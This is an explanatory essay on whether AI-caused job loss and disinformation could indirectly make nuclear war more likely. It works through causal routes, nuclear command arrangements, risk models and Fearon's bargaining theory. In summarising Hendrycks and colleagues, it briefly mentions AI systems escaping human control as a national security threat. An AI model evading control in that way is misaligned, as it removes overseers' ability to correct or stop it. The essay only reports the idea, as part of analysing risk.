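# AI, job loss and disinformation as indirect causes of nuclear conflict

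## What the claim says, link by link

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear war has mostly concerned AI inside weapons systems, such as software that helps interpret warning data or advises a commander. Some researchers argue that AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war from outside those systems. It might put enough people out of work, or spread enough false information, to weaken governments that have nuclear weapons and make their confrontations harder to manage. AI would then be a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Wilfred Wan, who directs the weapons of mass destruction programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), complains in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* that work on new technology and nuclear weapons has focused too narrowly on AI in nuclear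 command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which states order or withhold nuclear use.

In an invented example, a country with nuclear weapons has a nuclear-armed neighbour. Over eighteen months, its banks, insurers and call centres give AI the work of several hundred thousand people and stop hiring graduates. The governing party loses its majority and relies on the votes of a small nationalist party to stay in office. Then a border patrol comes under fire and eleven soldiers die. That evening a video spreads in which a general from the neighbouring state appears to order the killing of prisoners. The video is a deepfake, a recording made or altered with AI to look real. The army's analysts suspect this by midnight, but few people believe the government when it says so, and the nationalists threaten to bring down the cabinet unless it retaliates. The prime minister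 orders an air strike on a base across the border. The neighbour moves its missile launchers out of their garrisons, where they would be easy to destroy. The first country's commanders see this and have a few hours to decide whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack.

None of this has happened, and the sequence could stop at almost any point. Firms might start hiring again, the nationalists might be bluffing, or the video might go unnoticed.

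### Three routes

The story mixes three causal chains. They run at different speeds, and different facts would refute them.

The jobs route begins with displacement, the loss of jobs or of hiring because AI does the work. Displacement differs from exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do; a heavily exposed occupation can keep all its staff. Firms have to cut jobs faster than other employers hire. The job losses then have to cause hardship, which unemployment pay, savings or a partner's wage can prevent. Hardship in turn has to produce severe political instability, meaning mass unrest, violent contests for power, a coup, or a breakdown of institutions. Voting for another party after losing a job is not instability in this sense, and elections may give people a peaceful outlet for their anger.

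The link from instability to conflict abroad is less obvious than the ones before it. A government in trouble might start or escalate a foreign quarrel to win support, which political scientists call diversionary war, or a rival might exploit its weakness. But the government might also settle with the rival because it cannot handle another problem, or keep the army at home to police the streets. Even if conflict follows, the opponent has to be another nuclear-armed state, and the fighting has to escalate until someone uses a nuclear weapon.

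The slow information route starts with content. Herb Lin, an analyst and former member of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that large language models, the AI systems that write text on request, can produce corrupting material in enormous volume. They also take so little expertise to use that many more people could produce it. People then have to see the material, and it has to change what they believe or whom they trust. Distrust and division then have to build over years into political instability, and from there the path to conflict and nuclear use is the same as on the jobs route. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, describes a general distrust of evidence and expertise that leaves a society without a basic shared reality. In this essay,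 which introduces a magazine issue, he asserts that deepfakes contribute to the distrust but doesn't measure how much. The route breaks if most people ignore the material, or if it reaches mainly those who already agree with it. The claim that AI is a cause also fails if trust is falling for other reasons and would have fallen just as far without AI.

In the crisis information route, false content appears during a confrontation and reaches leaders, or a public that presses them. Checks fail to expose it before leaders take a step they would not otherwise have taken, and the other side responds. This all happens within hours or days and requires neither unemployment nor a long decline. Lin, whom Drollette quotes, thinks AI could worsen such a crisis by spreading falsehoods, overloading analysts and shortening the time for decisions. Dumbacher warns in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer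 for the Council on Foreign Relations, that deepfakes in the news or on social media could distort leaders' perceptions.

The step in this route most likely to fail is getting false content past leaders' checks, which are stricter for some decisions than others. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States rely on "dual phenomenology", which requires two independent methods to detect a nuclear launch before either state authorises retaliation. These methods include satellites and ground radar, so a video on a phone could not pass for an incoming missile. Leaders face no such technical test when they decide whether to bomb a camp or call up reserves. False content can therefore influence them most early in a crisis, while they are still choosing whether to hit back.

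### How the routes could feed each other

In the invented case, few people believed the government when it told the truth about the video. The jobs route could worsen the crisis information route in this way if people who have lost work, or fear they will, trust official sources less. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) provides some evidence on a related point from two preregistered experiments, one with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and one with 1,200 in the United States. Participants received a description of AI either as replacing human labour or as creating work, and those who received the labour-replacing version reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy. This does not show that they would disbelieve an army spokesman about a video, and the experiments measured self-reported attitudes, not behaviour in a crisis.

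The result also changes how the jobs route might start, because the effect came from what people believed AI was doing to employment, regardless of its actual effect. The same research team analysed survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, and in most of those countries the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Yet Armin Granulo, one of the researchers, says in the AlphaGalileo press release *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that the actual impact on the labour market is still limited. Fear of job loss could therefore drive part of the jobs route before AI has displaced many workers, and false stories about coming layoffs could cause that fear.

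The routes can also reinforce each other through a weak government, because a prime minister with a thin majority has less freedom to wait for analysts to finish their work. But they can dampen each other too. People who believe nothing they see online may not believe a fake, and a government paying for mass unemployment has less to spend on a war. Separate risk estimates for the jobs route and the slow information route may count the same riots twice, because both routes pass through political instability.

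### Weapons, deterrence and time

Nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The warhead estimates in the table below come from Kristensen and Korda and include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The last column follows *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares launch authority in all nine states.

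| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Who can order use (as of 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | President |
| United States | 5,042 | President |
| China | 620 | Central Military Commission, under the president |
| France | 370 | President |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Prime minister |
| India | 190 | Political council under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | 170 | Employment Control Committee, under the prime minister |
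| Israel | 90 | Prime minister |
| North Korea | 60 | Supreme leader |

Deterrence is meant to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the rival believes that enough weapons would survive a first strike and that someone would order their use. It also depends on the rival's leader getting accurate information and weighing it soberly. In the SIPRI release, Matt Korda says that observers can no longer assume this of some nuclear-armed states. He blames a drift towards authoritarian rule and does not mention AI, but his concern is relevant to any argument that political decay makes deterrence less reliable.

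Every nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. The United States leans towards speed. Its president alone can order nuclear use, a rule that the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948 and the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Senior officers may advise, but once the president decides, they have to transmit and carry out the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. India and Pakistan provide for collective deliberation, at least on paper. Lewis and Tertrais stress that legal authority to order a launch is different from the physical ability to carry one out. In every country, several people have to act on the order, and one of them might demand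 confirmation if it came unexpectedly.

Domestic politics has changed Pakistan's arrangements since that comparison, without any involvement of AI. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile. A new commander oversees nuclear command and reports through the army's own chain, according to *Pakistan Army*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Managing the stockpile does not in itself confer the legal right to order its use, but the army is now much closer to control of the weapons than it was under the line of succession Pakistani officials had earlier described, in which launch authority would pass to a military officer only after six authorities above him were out of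 action.

Warning times are short because ballistic missiles are fast and some rivals are close together. A Russian intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the United States. A submarine firing on a low trajectory could cut that to about ten, according to *Night of Murder*, Lewis's study of the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian one would reach Islamabad in less than six. He thinks it extremely unlikely that any warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated that a missile could fly between the two countries in as little as five minutes.

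These figures describe the worst case. Most situations would leave time for several people to take part in the decision, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), and a US president may also "ride out" an attack, absorbing it and retaliating later with the surviving forces. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* distinguishes the minutes available for a launch decision from the days available for managing a crisis. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, leaders had thirteen days to establish the facts and negotiate, although they would have had only minutes to make a launch decision once the Soviet missiles were operational. According to the paper, the time available for managing a crisis has shrunk in South Asia. A fake video is also most likely to do harm during that time.

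Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. It is low when one side could destroy the other's missiles in their garrisons but not after they have scattered, because both sides then have a reason to hurry. Lewis sees this pressure between India and Pakistan, though many Indian experts deny that their country is moving towards a strategy of pre-emption. In the invented case, the neighbour dispersed its launchers to protect them, but across the border the move looked like preparation for an attack. If the other side had struck the launchers for that reason, this would have been inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended because one misreads the other.

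### Tension, war and nuclear use

The claim that AI makes relations between nuclear-armed states "more dangerous" can refer to very different outcomes. The mildest is more tension, with threats, mobilisation and perhaps a limited clash. In February 2019, for example, India bombed what it called a terrorist camp in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter. The crisis eased after Pakistan released the pilot.

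War between nuclear-armed states is more serious than a clash, although the line between the two is blurred. It can also end without nuclear use. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles in May 2025, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Wan notes in the Global Challenges Foundation's report that a wave of AI-generated content accompanied the fighting. The fakes and the fighting happened together, but this does not show that one drove the other.

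No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Dumbacher mentions one explanation, a "nuclear taboo" so strong that leaders do not feel free to break it. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon even after a Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025 damaged more than 40 of its strategic bombers, though Wan thinks the outcome could have been far worse had Moscow seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to undermine its nuclear forces. Evidence that AI raises tension therefore does not by itself show that AI makes nuclear use more likely. Showing that would also require knowing how often crises turn into wars and wars turn nuclear, and there are too few past cases to estimate a reliable rate.

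### What a fair test would ask

Nobody has tested any of the three routes from end to end. Researchers cannot randomly assign mass unemployment to nuclear-armed states, AI has only recently begun to affect office work, and nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Labour economists study job loss, political scientists study unrest and war, and psychologists study persuasion, so assessing the whole chain means combining results from studies that were not designed to fit together.

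The claim has to specify the direction and size of each link. The direction may not be the expected one, since a shaken government may become more cautious abroad. The size matters because effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the yearly chance of serious political instability in some country from 2 to 3 per cent, and that instability doubles the yearly chance of war with a nuclear-armed rival from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The overall chance of war, which is the average of the 0.5 and 1 per cent figures weighted by the chance of instability, then rises from 0.51 to 0.515 per cent. That is a relative increase of about 1 per cent, much smaller than either link suggests alone, and nuclear use is still a further step away. Even a small increase may matter for a catastrophe of this size, especially if AI unsettles several rivals at once.

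The result one study measures must also be the cause the next link needs. The experiments on trust in democracy show how easily this can fail. They measured attitudes in Britain and the United States, while the next link in the jobs route requires unrest, possibly in a country with very different politics. Participants who were shown AI as a replacement for labour also said they were less willing to engage politically with its future development. That could mean people were withdrawing from politics, which would make mass unrest less likely.

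## Theories of AI as an indirect cause of catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes its definitions of "existential risk" and "risk factor" from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The paper's example is a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

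Mass unemployment and public distrust could both fit this definition of a risk factor, but so could a drought or a banking crisis, because the definition doesn't specify how much a factor must raise the risk. Calling AI a risk factor for nuclear war is therefore not very informative without an explanation of how much it raises the risk, and by what steps.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who work on AI governance, proposed structural risk as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, and an accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not expect. A structural risk arises when AI "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful", which can happen even if every system works properly and nobody means any harm. A bank that replaces its clerks with reliable software contributes to such a risk if enough other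 employers do the same. Forging a video of a general is misuse, but widespread distrust that makes people reject an honest denial is a structural risk. Developers can test a model for faults and block users who ask it for forgeries, but testing a single model would not show that a country was losing too many jobs at once.

### A map from present-day AI to nuclear war

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to show that AI could contribute to existential risk without becoming as capable as a person. They drew a graph that runs from current AI, through its effects on society, to the main sources of existential risk. The effects include changes in cybersecurity, in social media, and in how states relate to each other, to corporations and to their own citizens.

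In this graph, AI raises the risk of nuclear conflict by straining relations between states. Two nuclear-armed states compete over AI, the competition becomes military, and a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. Cyberattacks add to the tension, since AI may help a state steal its rival's secrets or protect its own.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram does not link false information directly to nuclear war. Its arrows from social media lead to pandemics, environmental risk and a box of general risk factors. Their text mentions nuclear war as a danger whose severity the public can influence, but the mechanism they describe is political paralysis, in which polarised voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise and the legislature fails to pass laws against existential risks of any kind. A paralysed legislature might neglect arms control and so fail to prevent a war, whereas the slow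 information route requires domestic division to help cause one.

The graph does not include job loss. It also does not show how strong each link is, so it is best read as a list of hypotheses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that relations between states deserve the most research because they affect five of the six sources of risk, but call any such ranking speculative. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, so the graph cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

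### Collapse by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single sudden event, typically caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions, including job loss, weaken institutions over years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

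Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for people to retrain. Few new jobs have replaced them, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. A universal basic income has fallen short because corporations resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers use household devices to attack power and communications networks.

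In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts interrupt essential services, financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of propaganda have made people distrust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too occupied with trouble at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts escalate into larger wars.

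Nuclear weapons play no part in this sequence. Kasirzadeh attributes the wars to desperation and opportunism, but she does not explain why governments that cannot restore their own electricity would fight abroad. The cyberattack also causes much of the harm in her scenario. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even in countries with full employment and a trusted press, so job loss matters to the outcome only if those countries would recover and the ones in her scenario would not.

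Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but it does little to show that societies cannot recover from them, since most of those economies did.

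The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength because it reflects how societies work, and she recommends monitoring for early signs that a threshold is near. But she doesn't say where the thresholds lie, which makes the theory hard to refute. She also allows for temporary recoveries during the build-up, so either a calm or a turbulent decade would be consistent with the theory.

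### Automation and the balance of power

Automation can also lead to war without making anyone desperate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat AI as a national security problem and advise governments to maintain political stability by improving the quality of decisions and combating "the disruptive effects of rapid automation". They place this advice under competitiveness, along with building chip factories and securing a supply of drones. They list rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control among the threats AI poses to national security, but not unemployment.

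Hendrycks and colleagues see a danger in automation because it could change the balance of power. Large numbers of capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled labour force, so a country's strength might come to depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has. If one state pulled far ahead, its rivals might sabotage or bomb its data centres while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents for considering such attacks. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

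On this account, a country could compensate every displaced worker generously and still alarm its rivals. A government might also have to choose between slowing automation to protect jobs, which could make it fear falling behind, and continuing to automate, which could increase anger at home.

### Writing the chain as a product

None of these theories offers a way to calculate the risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, come closer, although they start from a different place. They examine whether smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, make great-power conflict more likely as AI advances. Their first model follows a single war as it escalates:

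risk of great-power conflict = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

The first term is how often wars occur in places where great powers have interests or allies. The second is the probability that great powers join on opposing sides. As a rough guide to this probability, Kempkey and colleagues cite research on how often states act on their alliances. States do so 23 to 30 per cent of the time when researchers count all treaty obligations, and about 75 per cent when they count only specific military commitments. Changing which commitments are counted can therefore more than double both this term and the final result.

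The third term is the probability that such a war leads to a direct confrontation between great powers. For this they cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. The promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41.4 per cent of cases. This figure is only a loose guide, because an adversary can attack the ally without fighting the great power. The last term is the probability that diplomacy, communication and restraint fail to contain the confrontation.

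The result is an expected frequency because it is a product that starts with the rate of smaller wars, although Kempkey and colleagues write it as a probability of great-power conflict given a smaller war.

The Cold War is the main test of this model. It produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. Their evidence includes 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They worry that AI will weaken what helped leaders manage the danger, such as having hours to decide and reliable communication between capitals. But the record shows only that the product of the model's terms was small, not whether this was because escalation was rare or because de-escalation was very good. The case for worrying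 about AI is much stronger if de-escalation was the reason.

Their second model describes how smaller wars make the world more dangerous in general:

risk of great-power conflict = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

The instability effect is a multiplier. A value of 1.0 means smaller wars make no difference, and 1.2 means they raise the risk by a fifth. The other two terms are how often great powers would have crises without that effect and the share of those crises that end in fighting. Kempkey and colleagues take both as given and assess only the multiplier. It covers political damage from smaller wars, such as lost trust, strained alliances and leaders who exaggerate threats for domestic purposes. It also covers military damage, chiefly from the use of war zones to test AI weapons.

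Five variables affect both models.

| Shared variable | Effect on a particular war | Effect on relations between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Erodes trust between governments |
| Time for decisions | Leaves less room for human judgement | Lets crises outrun diplomacy |
| Perception of threats | Draws great powers in | Raises background tension |
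| Spread of AI capabilities | Makes wars involving armed groups more dangerous | Shifts the military balance |
| Erosion of norms | Makes intervention and escalation easier | Makes crises more frequent and harder to contain |

Disinformation belongs in the first row. Kempkey and colleagues think it could damage both crisis diplomacy and everyday trust, but much of the research they draw on concerns polarisation and violence within countries. They acknowledge that applying this research to relations between great powers is their own hypothesis, though they find some support in work on deepfakes and international conflict.

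The models by Kempkey and colleagues have no term for job loss. Unemployment could be included through its effect on domestic politics, but someone would have to add the steps linking job loss to a leader's foreign policy decisions. The models also measure great-power conflict, not nuclear use. They treat a war between India and Pakistan as a smaller war, so a nuclear exchange between the two would count as a possible first step toward great-power conflict rather than as the outcome being measured.

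When they call a rise in the instability effect "likely", they mean that they are fairly confident it will rise, even if only slightly. They say the overall effect of proxy wars may be small. They also do not model how the pathways interact, so their separate assessments understate the danger where pathways reinforce one another, and may count the same trend twice where pathways share a cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities.

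### What the arithmetic can hide

An estimate of the risk can depend as much on the form of the calculation as on the evidence. In an illustration with invented numbers, covering ten years, job losses from AI have a 30 per cent chance of causing severe hardship in a particular nuclear-armed state. That hardship has a 20 per cent chance of producing political instability, which has a 10 per cent chance of leading to war with a nuclear-armed rival. Such a war has a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.012 per cent (about 1 in 8,300).

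Another analyst might start from the total risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war from all causes is 5 per cent over the decade, and that AI's effects on jobs and information raise it by a tenth, to 5.5 per cent. That increase of half a percentage point is about forty times the first estimate, although both analysts could describe their assumptions as modest.

The gap arises partly because the first calculation covers one country and one route, while the second covers the whole world and every route. The second also starts from a large baseline and assumes a proportional effect on it. An effect of "a tenth" sounds cautious, but it replaces all the steps that the first analyst had to estimate.

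The chain can be used to check that assumption. In the example, AI-driven instability has a 6 per cent chance of occurring (0.3 × 0.2). If that instability were the only source of the extra half point, it would have to raise the chance of nuclear war by about 8 percentage points whenever it occurred, from 5 per cent to more than 13. The first analyst assumed that such instability leads to nuclear war only 0.2 per cent of the time. The analysts therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous an unstable nuclear-armed state is to other countries, and evidence about past turmoil and wars can help settle the disagreement.

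Small errors compound in a long chain, so raising each of the four estimates by half makes the result about five times larger. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. A 10 per cent chance of war, for example, should describe a country already in turmoil because of AI, and the figure for an ordinary year may be too low or too high. To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, an analyst must also subtract from the product the cases in which the country would have become unstable without AI or the war would have happened even if the country had stayed calm.

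Adding routes and countries narrows the gap. If all three routes were equally dangerous in all nine nuclear-armed states, there would be 27 chains, with a combined risk of about 0.3 per cent. This estimate is too high because the jobs route and the slow information route overlap, a war between two nuclear-armed states would be counted twice, and not all nine have a nuclear-armed rival they are at all likely to fight.

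A common cause can raise the estimate. Suppose the danger is greatest when both rivals are unstable. If hardship strikes each country independently, the chance that both become unstable is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36 per cent. If the same wave of automation hits both, the chance is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent, more than three times as high. Ordinary recessions often cross borders too, but a technology that firms everywhere adopt at about the same time could make simultaneous hardship more common. Neither figure includes the chance that two unstable governments would fight.

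### The case for more direct routes

Many researchers would look for the danger in AI's effects on weapons, military competition and the time leaders have to think, rather than in job loss or disinformation. They disagree about how far machines will take over nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will not let AI decide on a launch. There is no data from real nuclear wars on which to train such a system, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. A US defence law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. The article's main argument is that leaders confident enough to gain power will not surrender the most important decision they could ever make. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the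 Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This example exposes a gap in the political argument, because a confident leader may refuse to share the decision while alive but still want a machine to carry it out after their death. Published procurement requests are also unlikely to reveal a country's most secret programmes.

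Both works treat competition between states as a more serious danger than a machine launching nuclear weapons. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances in a war. A state that expects to fall permanently behind might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this as well. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if the competition worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

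Shorter decision times are the most concrete of these dangers. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. Defenders detect these missiles later because they can steer around sensors, though they are not much faster than older missiles. The article describes AI as helping to guide them but does not separate its contribution from that of the missiles' design. Leaders in South Asia already have much less time to respond, because missile flights there last only five to seven minutes.

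Deception also matters in this rival view. The AI Frontiers article lists political disinformation among the causes of miscalculation and reports that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It describes self-deception as more dangerous, particularly overconfidence about what one's own AI can do. Rendall and colleagues also expect large-scale deception, including by third parties, to make miscalculation worse in a crisis. These arguments support the crisis information route, but neither work identifies unemployment as a contributing cause of war.

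The direct routes have the advantage of beginning with hostile, nuclear-armed states, so they do not need AI to cause hardship, or hardship to cause instability. In the illustrative chain, those two steps alone removed 94 per cent of the cases. But the direct routes also have uncertain steps. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they consider it an open question whether this makes great-power conflict more likely. Cheap drones may favour defenders, which would be stabilising. Kempkey and colleagues also cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that there is no AI arms race in the strict sense, because military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races.

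A fair comparison of the jobs route and the military route would discount both for the uncertainty of each step. The two routes may also be connected, since a government that has lost public support over job losses might have less freedom to back down when a rival's AI programme alarms it. Automation could also reduce the risk of conflict. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid economic growth might ease tensions between states and make scarcity a less important cause of conflict, even if, as the jobs route assumes, the same growth put many people out of work.

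## Theories of how false information and domestic pressure lead to war

War harms both sides, so two states would each be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states so often fail to do this. Leaders may be irrational, or they may profit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon concentrates on a case that is harder to explain, in which rational leaders take all of the harm into account and still miss a deal that would suit both sides. He leaves leaders' private gains out of his model but calls them "very important empirically". An account of how job loss could lead to war has to include them, because unemployment would affect foreign policy mainly by changing what a leader stands to gain or lose at home.

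### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. Both costs are fractions of the territory's value, so a cost of 0.1 is as bad as losing a tenth of the territory. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will therefore accept any share above p − cA, and B will let A have any share below p + cB. Both sides prefer any settlement between these limits to fighting, and these settlements form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB.

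Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would do each side damage worth 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The model assumes that leaders do not like taking risks for their own sake, which Fearon finds plausible for nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception.

If false reports convince A that its chance of winning is 0.85, it will demand at least 0.75. B knows the true odds and will not concede more than 0.7, so no deal is acceptable to both. If A instead believed its chance was 0.75, it would demand at least 0.65 and could still settle. The error rules out every deal only if it exceeds the combined costs of war, here 0.2, and makes A overestimate its chances. Reports that exaggerated B's strength would make A settle for less.

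Errors on both sides add up. In Fearon's example, two states divide $100 and a war costs each $20. If each is certain of victory, each demands at least $80.

Fearon argues that war becomes possible when states have private information and a motive to lie about it. Ignorance alone does not explain war, because a state could tell its rival how strong it is, and both would gain. But a weak state would also claim to be strong to get better terms, so the rival has reason to doubt whatever it is told.

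Easy forgery adds to this problem by making genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has withdrawn its missile launchers. When forgery is difficult, footage of launchers returning to base appears 90 per cent of the time if B has withdrawn them and 10 per cent of the time if it has not. Seeing the footage raises A's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. If forgery becomes so easy that the footage appears 80 per cent of the time even when B has not withdrawn the launchers, seeing it raises A's confidence only to 53 per cent. The same disbelief would also make A less likely to be fooled by forged evidence of an attack.

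Rational states may also fail to settle because they cannot trust each other's promises. No authority above them enforces agreements, and Fearon traces preventive war, pre-emptive war and some fights over strategic territory to this problem. Domestic turmoil could create the same problem. If both sides recognise that turmoil has weakened a state's army, that state should accept a worse deal rather than fight. But if its rival expects it to recover, the rival may attack while it is weak, because the weakened state cannot credibly promise to respect the deal once it is strong again.

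Finally, the two sides may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that disputed things are often indivisible in themselves. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated, but convention and domestic politics ruled that out. Nationalism has likewise made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for seventeenth- and eighteenth-century princes. Powell (2006) treats indivisible issues as another form of the problem of trusting promises. On Fearon's account, propaganda could make a piece of land indivisible in practice by making it sacred to voters.

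*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. A single case would therefore neither refute nor confirm the theory, whether it was a crisis that ended peacefully despite many forgeries or a war that followed a forgery.

### Leaders with reasons of their own

The states in Fearon's model have no elections, coalitions or coups. If A's leader also gains a private benefit b from fighting, such as a better chance of staying in office, the leader demands at least 0.5 + b. B still concedes up to 0.7, so war follows only when b exceeds 0.2. Below that level, a leader who wants a diversion bargains harder and gets better terms. If b is 0.15, for example, A's leader can still settle for a share between 0.65 and 0.7.

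A leader who escapes the costs of war can still prefer a settlement to fighting. If A's leader ignores A's cost of 0.1, A's minimum demand rises to 0.6, but B will concede up to 0.7 to avoid its own cost. The range of possible settlements closes only if the leader wants war for its own sake or fears peace. Statistical tests of diversionary war examine whether troubled leaders often have these motives.

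Public anger can make a leader afraid to make peace. If A's leader would lose support worth 0.12 by settling, A's minimum demand rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A deal is still possible, because B will concede up to 0.70. But if B's leader faces the same penalty, B will concede at most 0.58, which is less than A will accept, so no settlement suits both.

| Change to the example | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Peaceful range |
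|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 wide |
| A wrongly believes it has a 0.85 chance of winning | 0.75 | 0.70 | None |
| A's leader gains 0.15 from fighting | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 wide |
| A's leader gains 0.25 from fighting | 0.75 | 0.70 | None |
| Both leaders lose 0.12 by settling | 0.62 | 0.58 | None |
| A believes 0.72 and its leader gains 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | None |

The last row combines the jobs route with the crisis information route. An error of 0.12 or a private benefit of 0.10 would each leave room for a deal on its own, but together they exceed 0.2. This is the best theoretical reason to study unemployment and disinformation together.

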